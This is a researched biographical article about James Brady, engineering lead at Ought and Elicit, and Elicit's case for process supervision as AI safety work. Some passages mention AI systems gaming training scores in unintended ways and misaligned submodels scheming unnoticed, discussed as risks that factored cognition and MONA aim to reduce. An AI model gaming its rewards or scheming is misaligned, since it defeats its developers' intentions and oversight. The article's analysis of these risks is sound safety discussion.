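# James Brady: Engineering Leader at Ought and Elicit

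## Career before Ought and the move into AI

James Brady is a British software engineer who ran engineering at Ought, a nonprofit AI lab, and then at Elicit, the company that Ought spun off in 2023. Before he took up AI, he spent about fifteen years in software, building ordinary products and managing the people who built them. None of his known jobs in that time was in machine learning. He has since explained in public why he moved to a lab concerned with AI safety and what his earlier skills turned out to be useful for.

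Both organisations worked with language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. Ought's larger concern was alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Ought*, an appeal to readers of an alignment forum, Paul Christiano called the lab "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", though he was both a donor and a board member. Maggie Appleton's *Joining Ought*, written when she became the lab's first product designer, made it look more like a maker of research tools. She described a group studying how machine learning could help people think through problems without clear-cut answers. Its main product was Elicit, an AI assistant that finds academic papers, synthesises them and extracts their questions, evidence and arguments.

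### IBM, Y Combinator and WebMynd

Brady seems to have studied computer science at Cambridge. The evidence for this is thin: The Org's *James Brady*, a profile of the kind that websites compile automatically, gives him a Cambridge degree, and Wellfound's *Trigger.io* has an entry for an unnamed co-founder with the same subject, university and first employer. For the employer there is better authority. In Brady and Wiggins, in *How To Hire AI Engineers*, an article with a podcast interview attached, Brady recalls leaving a "comfy engineering job at IBM" to go through Y Combinator in 2008. (Adam Wiggins, who co-founded the hosting company Heroku, was writing for Elicit at the time.)

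Y Combinator is a Silicon Valley programme that gives new companies a little money and three months of mentoring, then introduces them to investors. Brady has left no detailed account of his time there, but his co-founder, Amir Nathoo, describes it in The Daily Bolster's podcast interview *Deep Dive with Amir Nathoo*. Nathoo says he spent five years at IBM, starting at its software lab in Winchester, where he sometimes patched live banking systems at two in the morning. He left with an idea for a company, and a friend, who may well have been Brady, followed shortly afterwards. They supported themselves by consulting part-time and tried to raise a few tens of thousands of dollars from angel investors in London, which Nathoo compares to pulling teeth. Y Combinator interviewed them and offered $20,000 twenty minutes later.

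After some false starts the company became WebMynd, a browser add-on for keeping track of what people had read. According to Jed Christiansen's *Amir Nathoo, WebMynd, Cambridge & Y Combinator* (2009), by March of that year the Firefox version kept a visual record of visited pages so that users could return to them, let users share a page with friends in one click, and showed extra results beside every Google search. Nathoo said the extra results were the main purpose, because WebMynd could search pages behind a login and Google could not.

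WebMynd earned some revenue from advertisements and affiliate links on Google results pages, where space is valuable. Nathoo gives two reasons why this never grew into much of a business. Few people care enough about organising their browsing history to install a tool for it, and the toolbar companies that had reached a large audience did so by methods he found distasteful, such as quietly replacing a user's Google page with one of their own. WebMynd could have survived at its size, but the founders lost interest in running it.

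### Trigger.io and Forge

The team had built a system that let them write the add-on's code once and run it in several browsers. iPhone and Android apps also had to be written separately, in different languages, and most web developers knew neither language. So the company turned its system into a product for web developers, called Forge, and renamed itself Trigger.io.

Forge produced hybrid apps. Smashing Magazine's *Hybrid Mobile Apps* (2014) uses Trigger.io as one of its two examples of the more common type. The developer writes the app like a website, in HTML5, CSS and JavaScript. Forge wraps those files in a small native app, meaning one written in the phone's own language, that mainly opens a browser window with no address bar and runs the website inside it. Web pages cannot normally reach the camera or the file system, so the wrapper also contains a bridge. When the JavaScript requests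 a photograph, the bridge passes the request to native code, which opens the camera and returns the picture. According to the *Trigger.io Forge Documentation*, developers would need only a basic understanding of HTML and JavaScript, with no Objective-C or Java.

PhoneGap, a free and open-source tool, already did much the same, but Trigger wrote its own bridge. That decision led to a long argument in February 2012 under a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The post, *Why Trigger.io doesn’t use PhoneGap* (amirnathoo, 2012), claimed that Trigger's bridge was five times faster. On Android, Trigger let JavaScript call Java code directly through a feature of the built-in browser. PhoneGap avoided that feature because of a bug, which Trigger believed affected only the simulator that developers test on, not actual phones. The iPhone had no direct route, so Trigger's JavaScript requested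 a made-up web address beginning with "forge", which the native code intercepted.

An Adobe employee who worked on a competing PhoneGap service replied that the speed made no practical difference. He estimated from Trigger's own graphs that a PhoneGap call took about 14 milliseconds and a Forge call about 3. But taking a photograph takes the user at least 500 milliseconds, so the whole operation takes 514 milliseconds with PhoneGap and 503 with Forge, a saving of roughly two per cent. A Trigger co-founder answered that battery drain and responsiveness mattered a great deal on phones, and that some uses, such as a continuous feed from the motion sensor, would constantly send messages across the bridge. Other commenters called this co-founder James, so he was almost certainly Brady.

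For most apps, the Adobe employee had the stronger argument about speed. Trigger's other reason was more convincing. Its service also generated and built the finished app, and the company did not want someone else to control a part that everything else depended on. Several commenters used the same reasoning against Trigger. An app made with Forge contained Trigger's closed code and had to go through Trigger's servers, so a developer would be stuck if the company folded or raised its prices. Still, the speed claim influenced a competitor. *Slow native bridge on Android*, a request filed with PhoneGap's open-source project, Apache Cordova, cited Trigger's chart and asked for similar performance. The project marked the request critical and later closed it as fixed.

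Forge launched with a $1 million seed round, raised through the investor site AngelList according to Mobile World Live. FinSMEs' *Trigger Raises $1M in Seed Round of Funding* lists Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham among the backers, along with the funds SV Angel and 500 Startups. According to siliconindia's *Sahil Co-Founded Trigger Taps $1Million In Seed Funding*, the company had by then raised about $1.5 million in total and grown from three co-founders to a staff of 14 in a little under a year. Wellfound gives a total of $1.6 million, and Altss' *Trigger*, a copy of Y Combinator's own listing, gives $1.8 million. These may be running totals from different dates.

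The sources disagree more seriously about who the founders were. siliconindia lists Sahil Jain, Nathoo and Brady. According to *Changes at Trigger.io HQ*, on Trigger's own blog, Nathoo and Brady started the company in 2011. The Y Combinator listing gives Brady and Patrick Buckley, and places the company in the winter 2008 intake. Nathoo accounts for the different dates by explaining that WebMynd and Trigger.io were legally one company that changed direction, though it probably should have been two. Buckley may have been involved only in the WebMynd period, but that is a guess, and the listing is incomplete, since it leaves out Nathoo, who was chief executive under both names. Brady is the only person on all three lists. The Org lists him as chief technology officer, which fits his own description of his work in those years.

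Trigger.io grew further than WebMynd had and then levelled off. Nathoo blames the market first. The founders had bet that app developers would settle on one cross-platform tool for building user interfaces. Developers instead used many different frameworks or, most often, none, because they thought the interface was too important to hand to a supplier. He also blames the founders' decision to slow sales until the team could catch up with demand, after which the company never regained its momentum.

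### Square and Spring

Brady next worked on payroll software at Square, the payments company. Accounts differ on how he got there. Elicit's *Our team* says he founded startups in "personal knowledge management" (evidently WebMynd) and developer tools, then "brought a team to Square" to build its payroll product. Nathoo says Square acquired "predominantly the team". Nathoo had looked for a buyer in a different field because he no longer wanted to work on developer tools, and Square was then taking on founding teams to start new lines of business. Entrepreneur's *Amir Nathoo* credits Nathoo, not Brady, with leading the development of Square Payroll.

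Elicit's and Nathoo's accounts are compatible if Nathoo ran the product and Brady ran some of the engineers, which fits The Org's listing of Brady as an engineering manager at Square. But Elicit's wording alone gives him a larger part in the move than Nathoo's account supports. Square also did not absorb all of Trigger.io. At the end of 2015, *Winding down for the year* (2015), a post on the Trigger.io blog, was still reporting stable month-on-month growth to customers.

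Brady went from Square to Teespring (renamed Spring in 2021), an online service where people design and sell their own merchandise. According to Elicit, he became Teespring's vice-president of technology and led development of its platform for "creators", people with an online following who sell goods to their audience. Brady writes, more modestly, that he was "happily working" as the engineering manager of a big team at a late-stage startup when AI began to distract him.

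### From GPT-3 to Ought

Brady has given two slightly different accounts of that distraction, one in the article with Wiggins and one in the interview published with it. In the article, the turning point is 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write coherent sentences on demand. He had seen one or two technology cycles come and go, and this looked to him like something "categorically new", which he found exciting and somewhat disconcerting. In the interview, he guesses that it started in "2019 or so" and describes about a year of reading papers and books and practising.

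The difference probably matters little. According to the article, Brady was already following AI's progress before GPT-3 came out, so the model more likely led him to act on an existing interest. That interest may go back to 2017. The Org lists three online course certificates in neural networks and deep learning from that autumn, though nothing from Brady himself confirms them.

Brady at first assumed that the only way into AI was a master's degree in machine learning, and he talked to his boss about a sabbatical or a part-time distance course. In 2021 he decided instead to start a company that would make products from new research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a machine-learning model and why it gives the answers it does. This was a more natural step for him than the degree, because he had already been through the founding of a startup and his last one had also sold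 tools to other developers.

The startup needed advisers, and Brady asked Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, to be one. Stuhlmüller had a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT, had done postdoctoral research at Stanford, and had co-created WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic machine learning. Brady says in the interview that Stuhlmüller "countered" by suggesting that Brady come and run the engineering team, "which it turns out was a much better idea". Brady describes this as an offer from Elicit, but in 2021 Elicit was still a product of Ought, and he joined Ought.

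The change of plan sounds quick in the interview, but according to the article it took a few months, during which Brady learned more about Elicit and noticed that he was far more excited about it than about his own startup ideas. He says this was because Elicit applied language models to the practical problems of science and its business model seemed to him to fit the goals of AI safety. He gave both accounts about three years later while explaining how Elicit recruits engineers, a setting that favours a positive account of joining. The article also mentions a piece he wrote about his motives at the time, which would be better evidence than either account.

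Brady never took the degree. He says he could manage without it because building applications on language models "looks and smells and feels" much more like conventional software engineering than like deep machine-learning research, with a few key differences. He still ranks the move into AI with his 2008 move from IBM to Y Combinator.

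## His role at Ought and Elicit

Ought was tiny when Brady took over its engineering. In August 2022 the lab answered questions from the public on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. In Ought's *AMA* ("ask me anything"), the staff said there were ten of them, roughly half in the San Francisco Bay Area and the rest in New York, Texas, Spain and the UK. By his own chronology, Brady had joined in 2021 or soon afterwards. The Org places him in Brighton and lists him as head of engineering first at Ought and then at Elicit. He had previously managed a big team, but his team at Ought can only have been a handful of people. One of the staff told the forum that Ought was "really bottlenecked" on devops, the work of keeping software running reliably on its servers.

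Ought already had a lot of users for a lab of its size. More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, which Ought attributed entirely to word of mouth. Users told the lab that Elicit saved them an hour or two a week, but these were people who had chosen to keep using it, and Ought had not yet run a controlled trial. The lab had no real income from Elicit. It was experimenting with donations from researchers and thought it might later sell, for example, a way for organisations to run Elicit on their own documents.

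### What the team built

The idea for Elicit came before Brady joined. Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, Elicit's chief operating officer, told its history in the Latent Space podcast episode *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran experiments in which people stood in for future AI systems, and at the start of 2021 it decided to build a product. The first version of Elicit was a forecasting assistant that helped people turn vague beliefs about world events into probabilities. The founders learned that forecasters struggled more with the research behind the probabilities than with the probabilities themselves, and GPT-3 seemed general enough to help with research.

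The founders put up a bare web page with a sign-up form that asked people why they had come. The overwhelming majority wanted help with literature reviews. The founders had avoided these because they expected many other companies to build tools for them and because the work sounded hard, but they gave in. By August 2022, Ought had spent a year building Elicit around reviews of empirical research, and Brady was probably there for most of that year.

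A user of Elicit types in a question and gets a table of relevant papers. The user can add columns for further questions about each paper, such as how many people took part or what the main finding was, and a language model fills in the cells. By the time of the founders' interview, Elicit had more than 30 ready-made columns, and users could rewrite the instructions behind them. In 2023 the team added a search for concepts across papers, so users could ask for all the known effects of creatine, for example. It later added a way to chat with papers.

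According to UBC Wiki, Elicit added a feature for systematic reviews in February 2025. A systematic review tries to find and assess every study on a question. Guests on Latent Space said a review takes about five people more than a year. They might start with 10,000 papers and cut them to a few hundred or fewer. Usually two people then extract the details from each paper and a third checks them. The founders thought this work suited automation because its steps are regular.

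It is hard to tell how much of this work was Brady's own. While he held the job, Elicit credited him with leading the engineering team but named no feature as his. In the interview, he also nearly always describes technical decisions as things "we" did. Adam Wiggins, his co-author, says Elicit's single interface has several dozen separate paths behind it, for search, data extraction, chat and so on, and credits the team with choosing a model for each. Brady's clearest personal credit is for the article on hiring AI engineers. The interview's host calls him the article's primary author, and Wiggins says he was supporting Brady. Judging by his title, Brady presumably had a say in most of what his small engineering team released.

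### The spin-off

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate company. As a nonprofit, Ought had no shares to sell to investors, so it could grow only as fast as donations allowed. The sale was delicate because Stuhlmüller and Byun ran Ought and would also run the buyer, and US law bars a charity from transferring assets to insiders for less than they are worth.

The decision to sell therefore went to directors with no interest in the new company. The board identified them in a statement on Ought's website as the AI researchers Owain Evans and Paul Christiano and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Christiano had donated to Ought, but a donation brings no shares. Nonprofit lawyers advised the directors, who obtained an independent valuation of Ought's intellectual property. Ought then sold that property to Elicit and transferred most of its staff there. It received an equity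 stake in Elicit, apparently as at least part of the payment. The board called this a prudent financial decision for Ought in its own right. Outsiders cannot check that because the statement gives neither the price nor the size of the stake.

Ought went nearly dormant. Its board expected it to do little for the next few years and said Ought might resume its work if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Brady had worked for the nonprofit for about two years before his job moved to Elicit.

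That company started with $9 million in seed funding. According to Elicit, the venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. By then, Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users, twenty times as many as thirteen months earlier.

Elicit chose to be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in its charter. If Elicit is incorporated in Delaware, as most venture-backed American startups are, its directors must also balance the interests of people the company materially affects, and report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the benefit.

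The law does not cap profits or rank the benefit above them, and it does not require an outside audit or a public report. The company pays tax like any other. If the directors of a private company neglect the balance, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent can sue, so Elicit's users could not. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status.

The founders told Latent Space that the change was "really not that eventful", since Ought was already releasing software every week. They saw the status as a way to state openly that Elicit would be "opinionated about how we make money". They expected little conflict in practice, because a research tool that did not help people find the truth would not sell.

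A year earlier, at the forum session, a member of Ought's staff had been less confident. They described the strain of serving both users and alignment research, when work that is valuable to one may be no use to the other, and guessed that Ought would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". The founders' argument doesn't really address this concern, because it gives Elicit a reason to be accurate, which customers will pay for, but no reason to keep doing alignment research that customers won't pay for. The legal status doesn't settle the question either, since it leaves the directors to decide the balance.

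### Whether he co-founded Elicit

The evidence suggests that Brady is not a co-founder of Elicit, although some descriptions call him one. On its team page, Elicit gives that title only to Stuhlmüller and Byun and lists Brady after them in the leadership group. Ought had already listed the same two people as cofounders on an earlier team page, so the title predates the spin-off.

Brady is not known to have called himself a co-founder of Elicit either. In his article with Wiggins, he calls Stuhlmüller the "founder of Elicit", and his own byline reads "Head of Engineering". The byline directly below describes Wiggins as a cofounder of two other organisations, so Brady could easily have used the word if it applied to him. The Org lists him as a co-founder only of the company behind Trigger.io. That earlier startup may be the source of the confusion, though this is a guess.

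Elicit already existed as a product, with a name and a direction, when Stuhlmüller invited Brady to run its engineering. One could still argue that Brady was a founder because he was on the staff when Elicit became a company in 2023, but so were most of the people who had worked at Ought, and nobody calls them all founders.

Elicit has used the title "co-founder" loosely. Stuhlmüller started Ought before Byun joined, but he told Latent Space that the organisation had since changed so much that it was "fair to say that she co-founded it". So at Elicit the title partly reflects how much someone shaped the organisation. The company could have given it to Brady on the same grounds, but has not.

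### Elicit from 2024 to 2026

Elicit was still small after the spin-off, with 12 staff when its founders spoke to Latent Space some time before Brady's own interview in June 2024. By then it was charging for its more expensive features, and the interviewer mentioned an announcement that it had reached a million in revenue after four months.

In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation. Spark Capital and Footwork led the round. The company reported more than 400,000 users a month and said it would expand beyond academic research into helping organisations make decisions. Monthly use had doubled in about 17 months, which is fast for most companies but much slower than before the spin-off.

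By October 2026, Elicit was advertising on its home page, *AI for research & decision-making*, that it was "trusted by over 5 million researchers". This figure probably counts everyone who has ever used Elicit. If so, it should be compared with the 45,000 people who had tried the tool by August 2022, and it doesn't show how many use it in a given month.

Elicit now does much more than produce tables of papers. It searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. In August 2026 it formally introduced its Research Agent, which gathers evidence from scientific databases, public data and a customer's own documents and turns it into reports, figures or slides with citations. A month earlier it had released connections that let other companies' AI agents use Elicit directly. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026), in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, announced shared projects and sessions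 for teams. Kadir Annamalai, a product manager at Elicit, had also worked at Spring. The newest addition is a scheduling feature. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (2026) gives the example of a task that runs every Monday to find new evidence on a type of cancer therapy, update the existing summary and report what changed.

Brady led engineering for only part of this. On 1 April 2026 Elicit's team page still listed him as Head of Engineering, with nine other people under engineering. By 5 June Elicit listed him as Head of Government Partnerships and Justin Reppert, one of those nine, as Head of Engineering. The change may have come somewhat earlier, since company web pages often lag behind events. Reppert is a machine learning engineer with a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics who previously worked on evaluations of international development projects. Both men still held these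 titles on 1 December 2026, when the page listed 26 people.

### The government role

Neither Brady nor Elicit has publicly explained what the new job involves. The company removed the line about leading the engineering team from his biography without replacing it. It has a separate head of sales, which is weak evidence that the job involves more than selling subscriptions to ministries.

Elicit at least has an obvious reason to want someone in the role. Its *AI for policy research*, a page for people who advise governments, argues that policy researchers have to cover a lot of evidence under intense time pressure, and that Elicit's tools let them do so without losing rigour.

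Two British projects have looked into this, both before Brady changed jobs. In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, worked with two government departments to compare evidence reviews done with and without AI. One researcher, working without AI, reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. Another did the same review with the help of ChatGPT, Claude, Elicit and a similar tool called Consensus. According to the team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, the researcher with AI finished in 23 per cent less time. Because only one person did each review, some or all of that gap could be due to differences between the two researchers. The result also cannot show how much Elicit contributed compared with the other tools.

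The other project tested Elicit specifically. NIHR's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) describes how a publicly funded health research unit planned to use Elicit to repeat a 2025 study on promoting physical activity among older, disadvantaged people. The work was due to run from November 2025 to January 2026. The unit noted that some government and health bodies were already using Elicit, although nobody yet knew how reliable it was for them.

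## His case for Elicit as AI safety work

During Ought's question session in August 2022, someone asked why the lab thought its approach was better than working directly on alignment. Brady added a short reply to Stuhlmüller's answer. He wrote that earlier research had given the field some idea of which approaches to avoid, but that the field still lacked "safety attractors", meaning alternatives that are safer than the current way of building AI and can also compete with it. Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that there was a better way to do certain complex tasks, so that other developers would adopt the method "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

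Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on persuading AI companies to care about safety. But it is hard for Elicit to fulfill, because the method has to be safer than the usual one and at least as good at the work, and other developers have to copy the method as well as the product.

The word "attractor" probably came from Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay Brady had commented on in draft. Ought used the word for a way of building systems that developers find hard to abandon once they adopt it.

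Brady wrote only four comments in the session. Stuhlmüller, who posted as stuhlmueller, made most of the technical arguments. One mirror of the forum leaves out commenters' names, so readers could easily credit Brady with his colleague's arguments.

### The double-blind example

Ought built Elicit on factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into smaller ones that people or models can answer and check separately. Yonatan Cale, a developer who asked many of the session's questions, wanted to see a typical task for a submodel, a model that handles one small part of the work.

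Brady's example was the question "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment, so their expectations are less likely to distort the results. Brady split the question into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. To determine whether the participants were blinded, the system would check whether there was a placebo and whether people knew if they were in the placebo group. To determine whether there was a placebo, it would find the paragraphs about placebos and check whether each one states that there was one.

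At that level, the submodel has one paragraph and one fairly easy question. Brady said a typical response might be a confidence level and pointers to the most relevant phrases. The system would then combine these small answers to answer the larger questions. When Cale asked whether users really wanted this information, Brady said they did, because judging the strength of evidence takes up a lot of researchers' time.

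Each step produces something a person can read, so a developer can use process supervision, which means judging the steps as well as the final answer. The usual alternative is end-to-end training, in which the developer scores only the final answer and trains the whole system to improve that score.

*The spectrum* illustrates the difference with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. Training tunes MuZero's three parts together to win, so the part that looks like a model of the game world need not represent anything a person would recognise.

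Ought preferred to supervise the process for two reasons. A system trained on a score may learn to get high scores in ways its developers never wanted. And for some important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, no score is available in time to train on. Ought practised the method on the double-blind question, which doesn't have this second problem because anyone can check the answer by reading the paper.

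Errors accumulate when a question is split into parts. Suppose an answer needs five sub-answers, each 95 per cent reliable, and their errors are independent. All five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

Asking the same question of many paragraphs also makes false alarms more likely. If a submodel wrongly detects a placebo in 2 per cent of paragraphs, and is run on 60 paragraphs from a paper on a trial that had none, it has about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one. So the system has to weigh the paragraphs against each other rather than accept the first positive answer. Done well, this can make the overall answer more reliable than any single reading.

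The breakdown can also be wrong. A trial that compares two drugs in identical capsules can be double-blind without a placebo, so a system that followed Brady's outline too literally could answer every sub-question correctly and still misjudge the trial. He offered the outline only as an illustration, but a real system would need a correct breakdown.

### Objections and replies in 2022

Cale worried that the submodels might be misaligned. He also asked why, if human feedback is enough to align a submodel, it isn't enough to align one big model. Stuhlmüller replied that smaller models would be less likely to scheme without anyone noticing, and that narrow, well-specified tasks would make it easier to collect feedback and to test a model deliberately for failures.

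Stuhlmüller's answer depends on the parts being small, but in practice they weren't always. In experiments published a few months later, Ought used text-davinci-002, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, for much of the work. Ought could decide how to combine the parts, but it had no control over how OpenAI had trained the model.

Cale also worried that harmless parts could add up to a system that was extremely effective at the wrong thing. He doubted that limiting Elicit to giving advice would help. Stuhlmüller agreed, writing that for an AI as capable as a person, "there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions". He argued instead that developers would know what each part did and could infer from that how the whole system would behave. He admitted that Ought would never avoid end-to-end training entirely, but thought that even reducing it would help.

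This reply is reasonable for a system with a few dozen steps, but less convincing for the system Elicit described in October 2023, when it was building infrastructure to "orchestrate millions of AI workers". People can check any one step of such a system but not all of them, and the interactions between steps are harder to reason about.

The next dispute was about misuse. Brady had told Cale that factored cognition could extend to much other knowledge work where tasks are fuzzy, open-ended or slow to show results, such as journalism, think-tanks and policy work. Stuhlmüller argued that a tool built for careful reasoning would be less useful for other purposes than tools made for them. Cale answered that careful reasoning is about as general a purpose as there is, and that someone could use it to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller granted that misuse was a concern, but he thought it more tractable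 than alignment because it was more like problems people already face. He said Ought could address it by monitoring and restricting how people used Elicit.

Cale asked whether Ought would think twice about the product if it could not monitor use. Lorenzo Buonanno, another participant, asked whether speeding up technology was a good thing in general. Neither seems to have received a reply.

Stuhlmüller had addressed part of Buonanno's question earlier that year, in the comments under Ought's summary of its plans. He expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall by improving people's thinking about it and by moving AI development towards a safer method, even if Elicit also contributed somewhat to AI capabilities. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI research a lot, it would be just as useful for safety research.

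The effect also depends on who uses the tool. If many more people work on making AI powerful than on making it safe, a tool that helps everyone equally will mostly help the larger group. Stuhlmüller seems to have seen this problem, since he said Ought would concentrate on supporting safety researchers and was "not doing this very well today". The commenter he was answering remained uneasy, writing that important decision-makers rarely seem to care enough about extreme risks, even foreseeable ones such as pandemics.

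In answer to a question about confirmation bias, Brady described a potential harm of Elicit: making papers easier to find also makes it easier for people to find only papers that support what they already believe. He loosely distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident, because good reasoning is hard and slow, from those who go looking for support for their beliefs.

For people who search one-sidedly by accident, Ought wanted to make good reasoning at least as easy. Elicit's "possible critiques" feature looked for papers that reached different conclusions and showed them when a user opened a paper's details. Elicit displayed citation counts but did not use them to rank papers, so famous authors had no advantage. Brady also thought that Elicit's first users, professional researchers, were "relatively immune" to this mistake because they cared about careful reasoning.

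He conceded that people looking for one-sided evidence might find Elicit slightly more useful than the alternatives for now. In the longer run, he expected that other search tools built on language models would serve them just as well, and that better tools would make their misleading arguments easier to expose.

Brady gave no measurements to show that these features worked. Someone skimming a table for support might never open the paper and see the critique. Professional researchers also have theories and careers to defend, so his confidence in them looks too high. His point about exposing bad arguments is stronger, although someone has to check them.

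### Competing with end-to-end training

Brady's argument depends most on whether a factored system can do the work as well as one trained end-to-end. Stuhlmüller had set Ought the goal of matching or exceeding, at each stage, what end-to-end training could do with the language models of the time.

*The spectrum* acknowledged that developers could almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure. Research on vision and language had started with more structured systems, and end-to-end training had replaced them.

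Ought's most detailed evidence came from *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). Brady is not an author, but he is thanked in the acknowledgements for helping two of the authors, Justin Reppert (his eventual successor) and Luke Stebbing, manage their work.

The team started with a simple breakdown of a task and tested it on papers for which they already had correct answers. When the system got something wrong, they used ICE, a tool they had built to record every call to a model, to find the step that failed. They then improved that step and repeated the process. The table compares the final versions with a method Elicit was already using, which found the most relevant paragraph and answered from that alone.

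| Task | Number tested | Elicit's existing method | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

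The placebo task is almost the same as the lower part of Brady's example. The existing method got 14 of the 48 trials wrong, and in each of those 14 it had failed to find the passage that most clearly mentioned the placebo. The team added two ways of looking for a placebo. The system checked each paragraph for one and combined the results. It also listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could have told which group they were in.

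Nearly all the improvement came from asking about each paragraph. The questions about groups, which were closer to the upper part of Brady's outline, contributed almost nothing because the system kept concluding that participants might have known their group. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" did nearly as well, at 94 per cent, though it could describe the placebo only 10 per cent of the time.

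More steps did not always help either. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, choosing paragraphs better raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent, but adding a step to discard unnecessary paragraphs lowered it to 54. Showing the model examples of answers written by an expert brought it to 70.

These are large gains, but they come from comparing better breakdowns with simpler ones. The team did not compare factored systems with end-to-end training, so the gains do not show that factored systems can beat it. The closest the team came to testing an undivided question was on the placebo task, where putting the text of the paper into a single prompt scored 69 per cent for detecting a placebo and 30 per cent for describing it.

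Even this comparison is now badly out of date. The model could read only a few thousand words at a time, and Reppert and colleagues say breaking tasks down helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Current models can read a whole paper at once. The team expected something like this, and warned that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

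Some encouraging evidence came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step of a model's reasoning with feedback on the final result. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, even when OpenAI judged it by final answers. But the steps belonged to one continuous chain of reasoning, and OpenAI did not divide the work among separate submodels, so the result supports process supervision more than it supports Elicit's design.

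Developers of reasoning models then had great success rewarding outcomes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained largely by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's researchers also tried rewarding individual steps and reported that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. The self-interested competitor Brady imagined would have had good reason to copy DeepSeek.

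Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a computer can often check the answer. Ought's argument was always stronger for tasks where nobody can check quickly, and Elicit still thinks models fall short on these. In *Planning is unsolved*, a post from May 2026, Elicit accepted that models were getting better at long tasks but said they still gave little help with planning, such as planning a drug's clinical development. That is plausible, but Elicit sells a product for such work, and a gap in today's models doesn't show that factored systems will fill it.

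Part of Ought's idea has survived in alignment research under another name. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an Alignment Forum post that discusses an earlier piece by Stuhlmüller and Byun, gained a note in January 2025 that people now also call the idea MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The AI learns from a supervisor's approval of each step, and the supervisor considers the long-term consequences. The AI gets no reward for the eventual outcome, so it has no incentive to set up a trick that would benefit it many steps later. MONA still involves supervising each step but does not require a separate submodel for each one.

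Elicit's public case had also changed since Brady's comment. In October 2023 Elicit was betting that demonstrations, regulation, self-regulation and argument would make process-based systems dominant. Brady had relied on self-interest alone, so the later case was easier to defend.

### Independent tests of Elicit

Outside researchers have tested Elicit as a finished product but have not examined its separate steps. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison because it tested Elicit against ChatGPT, a general chatbot. The researchers took 30 articles from three systematic reviews and had both tools extract the study design, participant characteristics and one item specific to each review. They then compared the results with data that two people had extracted independently.

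Elicit scored 92 per cent on both precision (how much of what it extracted was right) and recall (how much of the relevant information it found). ChatGPT scored 91 per cent on precision and 89 per cent on recall, and the differences could easily be due to chance. On study design, the item closest to Brady's example, Elicit got all 30 articles right and ChatGPT got 29. On the items specific to each review, Elicit scored 77 per cent and ChatGPT 80. Elicit gave false information in four of its 90 extractions and ChatGPT in three.

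If factoring gave Elicit a very large advantage, it would probably have shown up here. A moderate one could have been missed, since the uncertainty range for recall ran from about 5 percentage points worse for Elicit to about 12 points better. Elicit was more convenient, however, because it could process all the articles together, while the team had to start a new ChatGPT conversation for each one. Convenience is a self-interested reason to choose Elicit, but other companies could offer the same convenience without adopting process supervision.

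*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's extractions from 20 randomised trials with human reviewers' summaries on a nursing website. The researchers ran the test because the only accuracy figures they knew of came from Elicit itself, which reported doing 13 to 26 per cent better than trained research staff. Elicit contradicted the reviewers in only 4.3 per cent of cases, but in another 45.7 per cent it left out something important. It did worst on the effects of the treatment, where its answers were incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials.

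In 29.3 per cent of cases, Elicit gave correct information that the reviewers had left out, so the human summaries were not a perfect standard. Both teams ran their tests in the summer of 2024. Bianchi and colleagues note that Elicit handled tables better by early 2025, and its current accuracy may be considerably better.

Elicit's search has received a similar assessment. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* tested it on four existing reviews. In each case, Elicit found suitable studies that the original authors had missed, and a high proportion of its results were relevant. The paper still concluded that Elicit might not be ready to replace traditional searching and recommended it for preliminary work, such as estimating the cost of a review.

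People who use these tools for published reviews still check the results. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools in general sometimes omit results or invent numbers when extracting data, and that these errors can reach the final calculations unnoticed. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review of services for people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract data, and one of three reviewers then checked each item. Elicit showed the reviewers where each item appeared in its source paper, much as Brady had described in 2022, and this probably made checking quicker.

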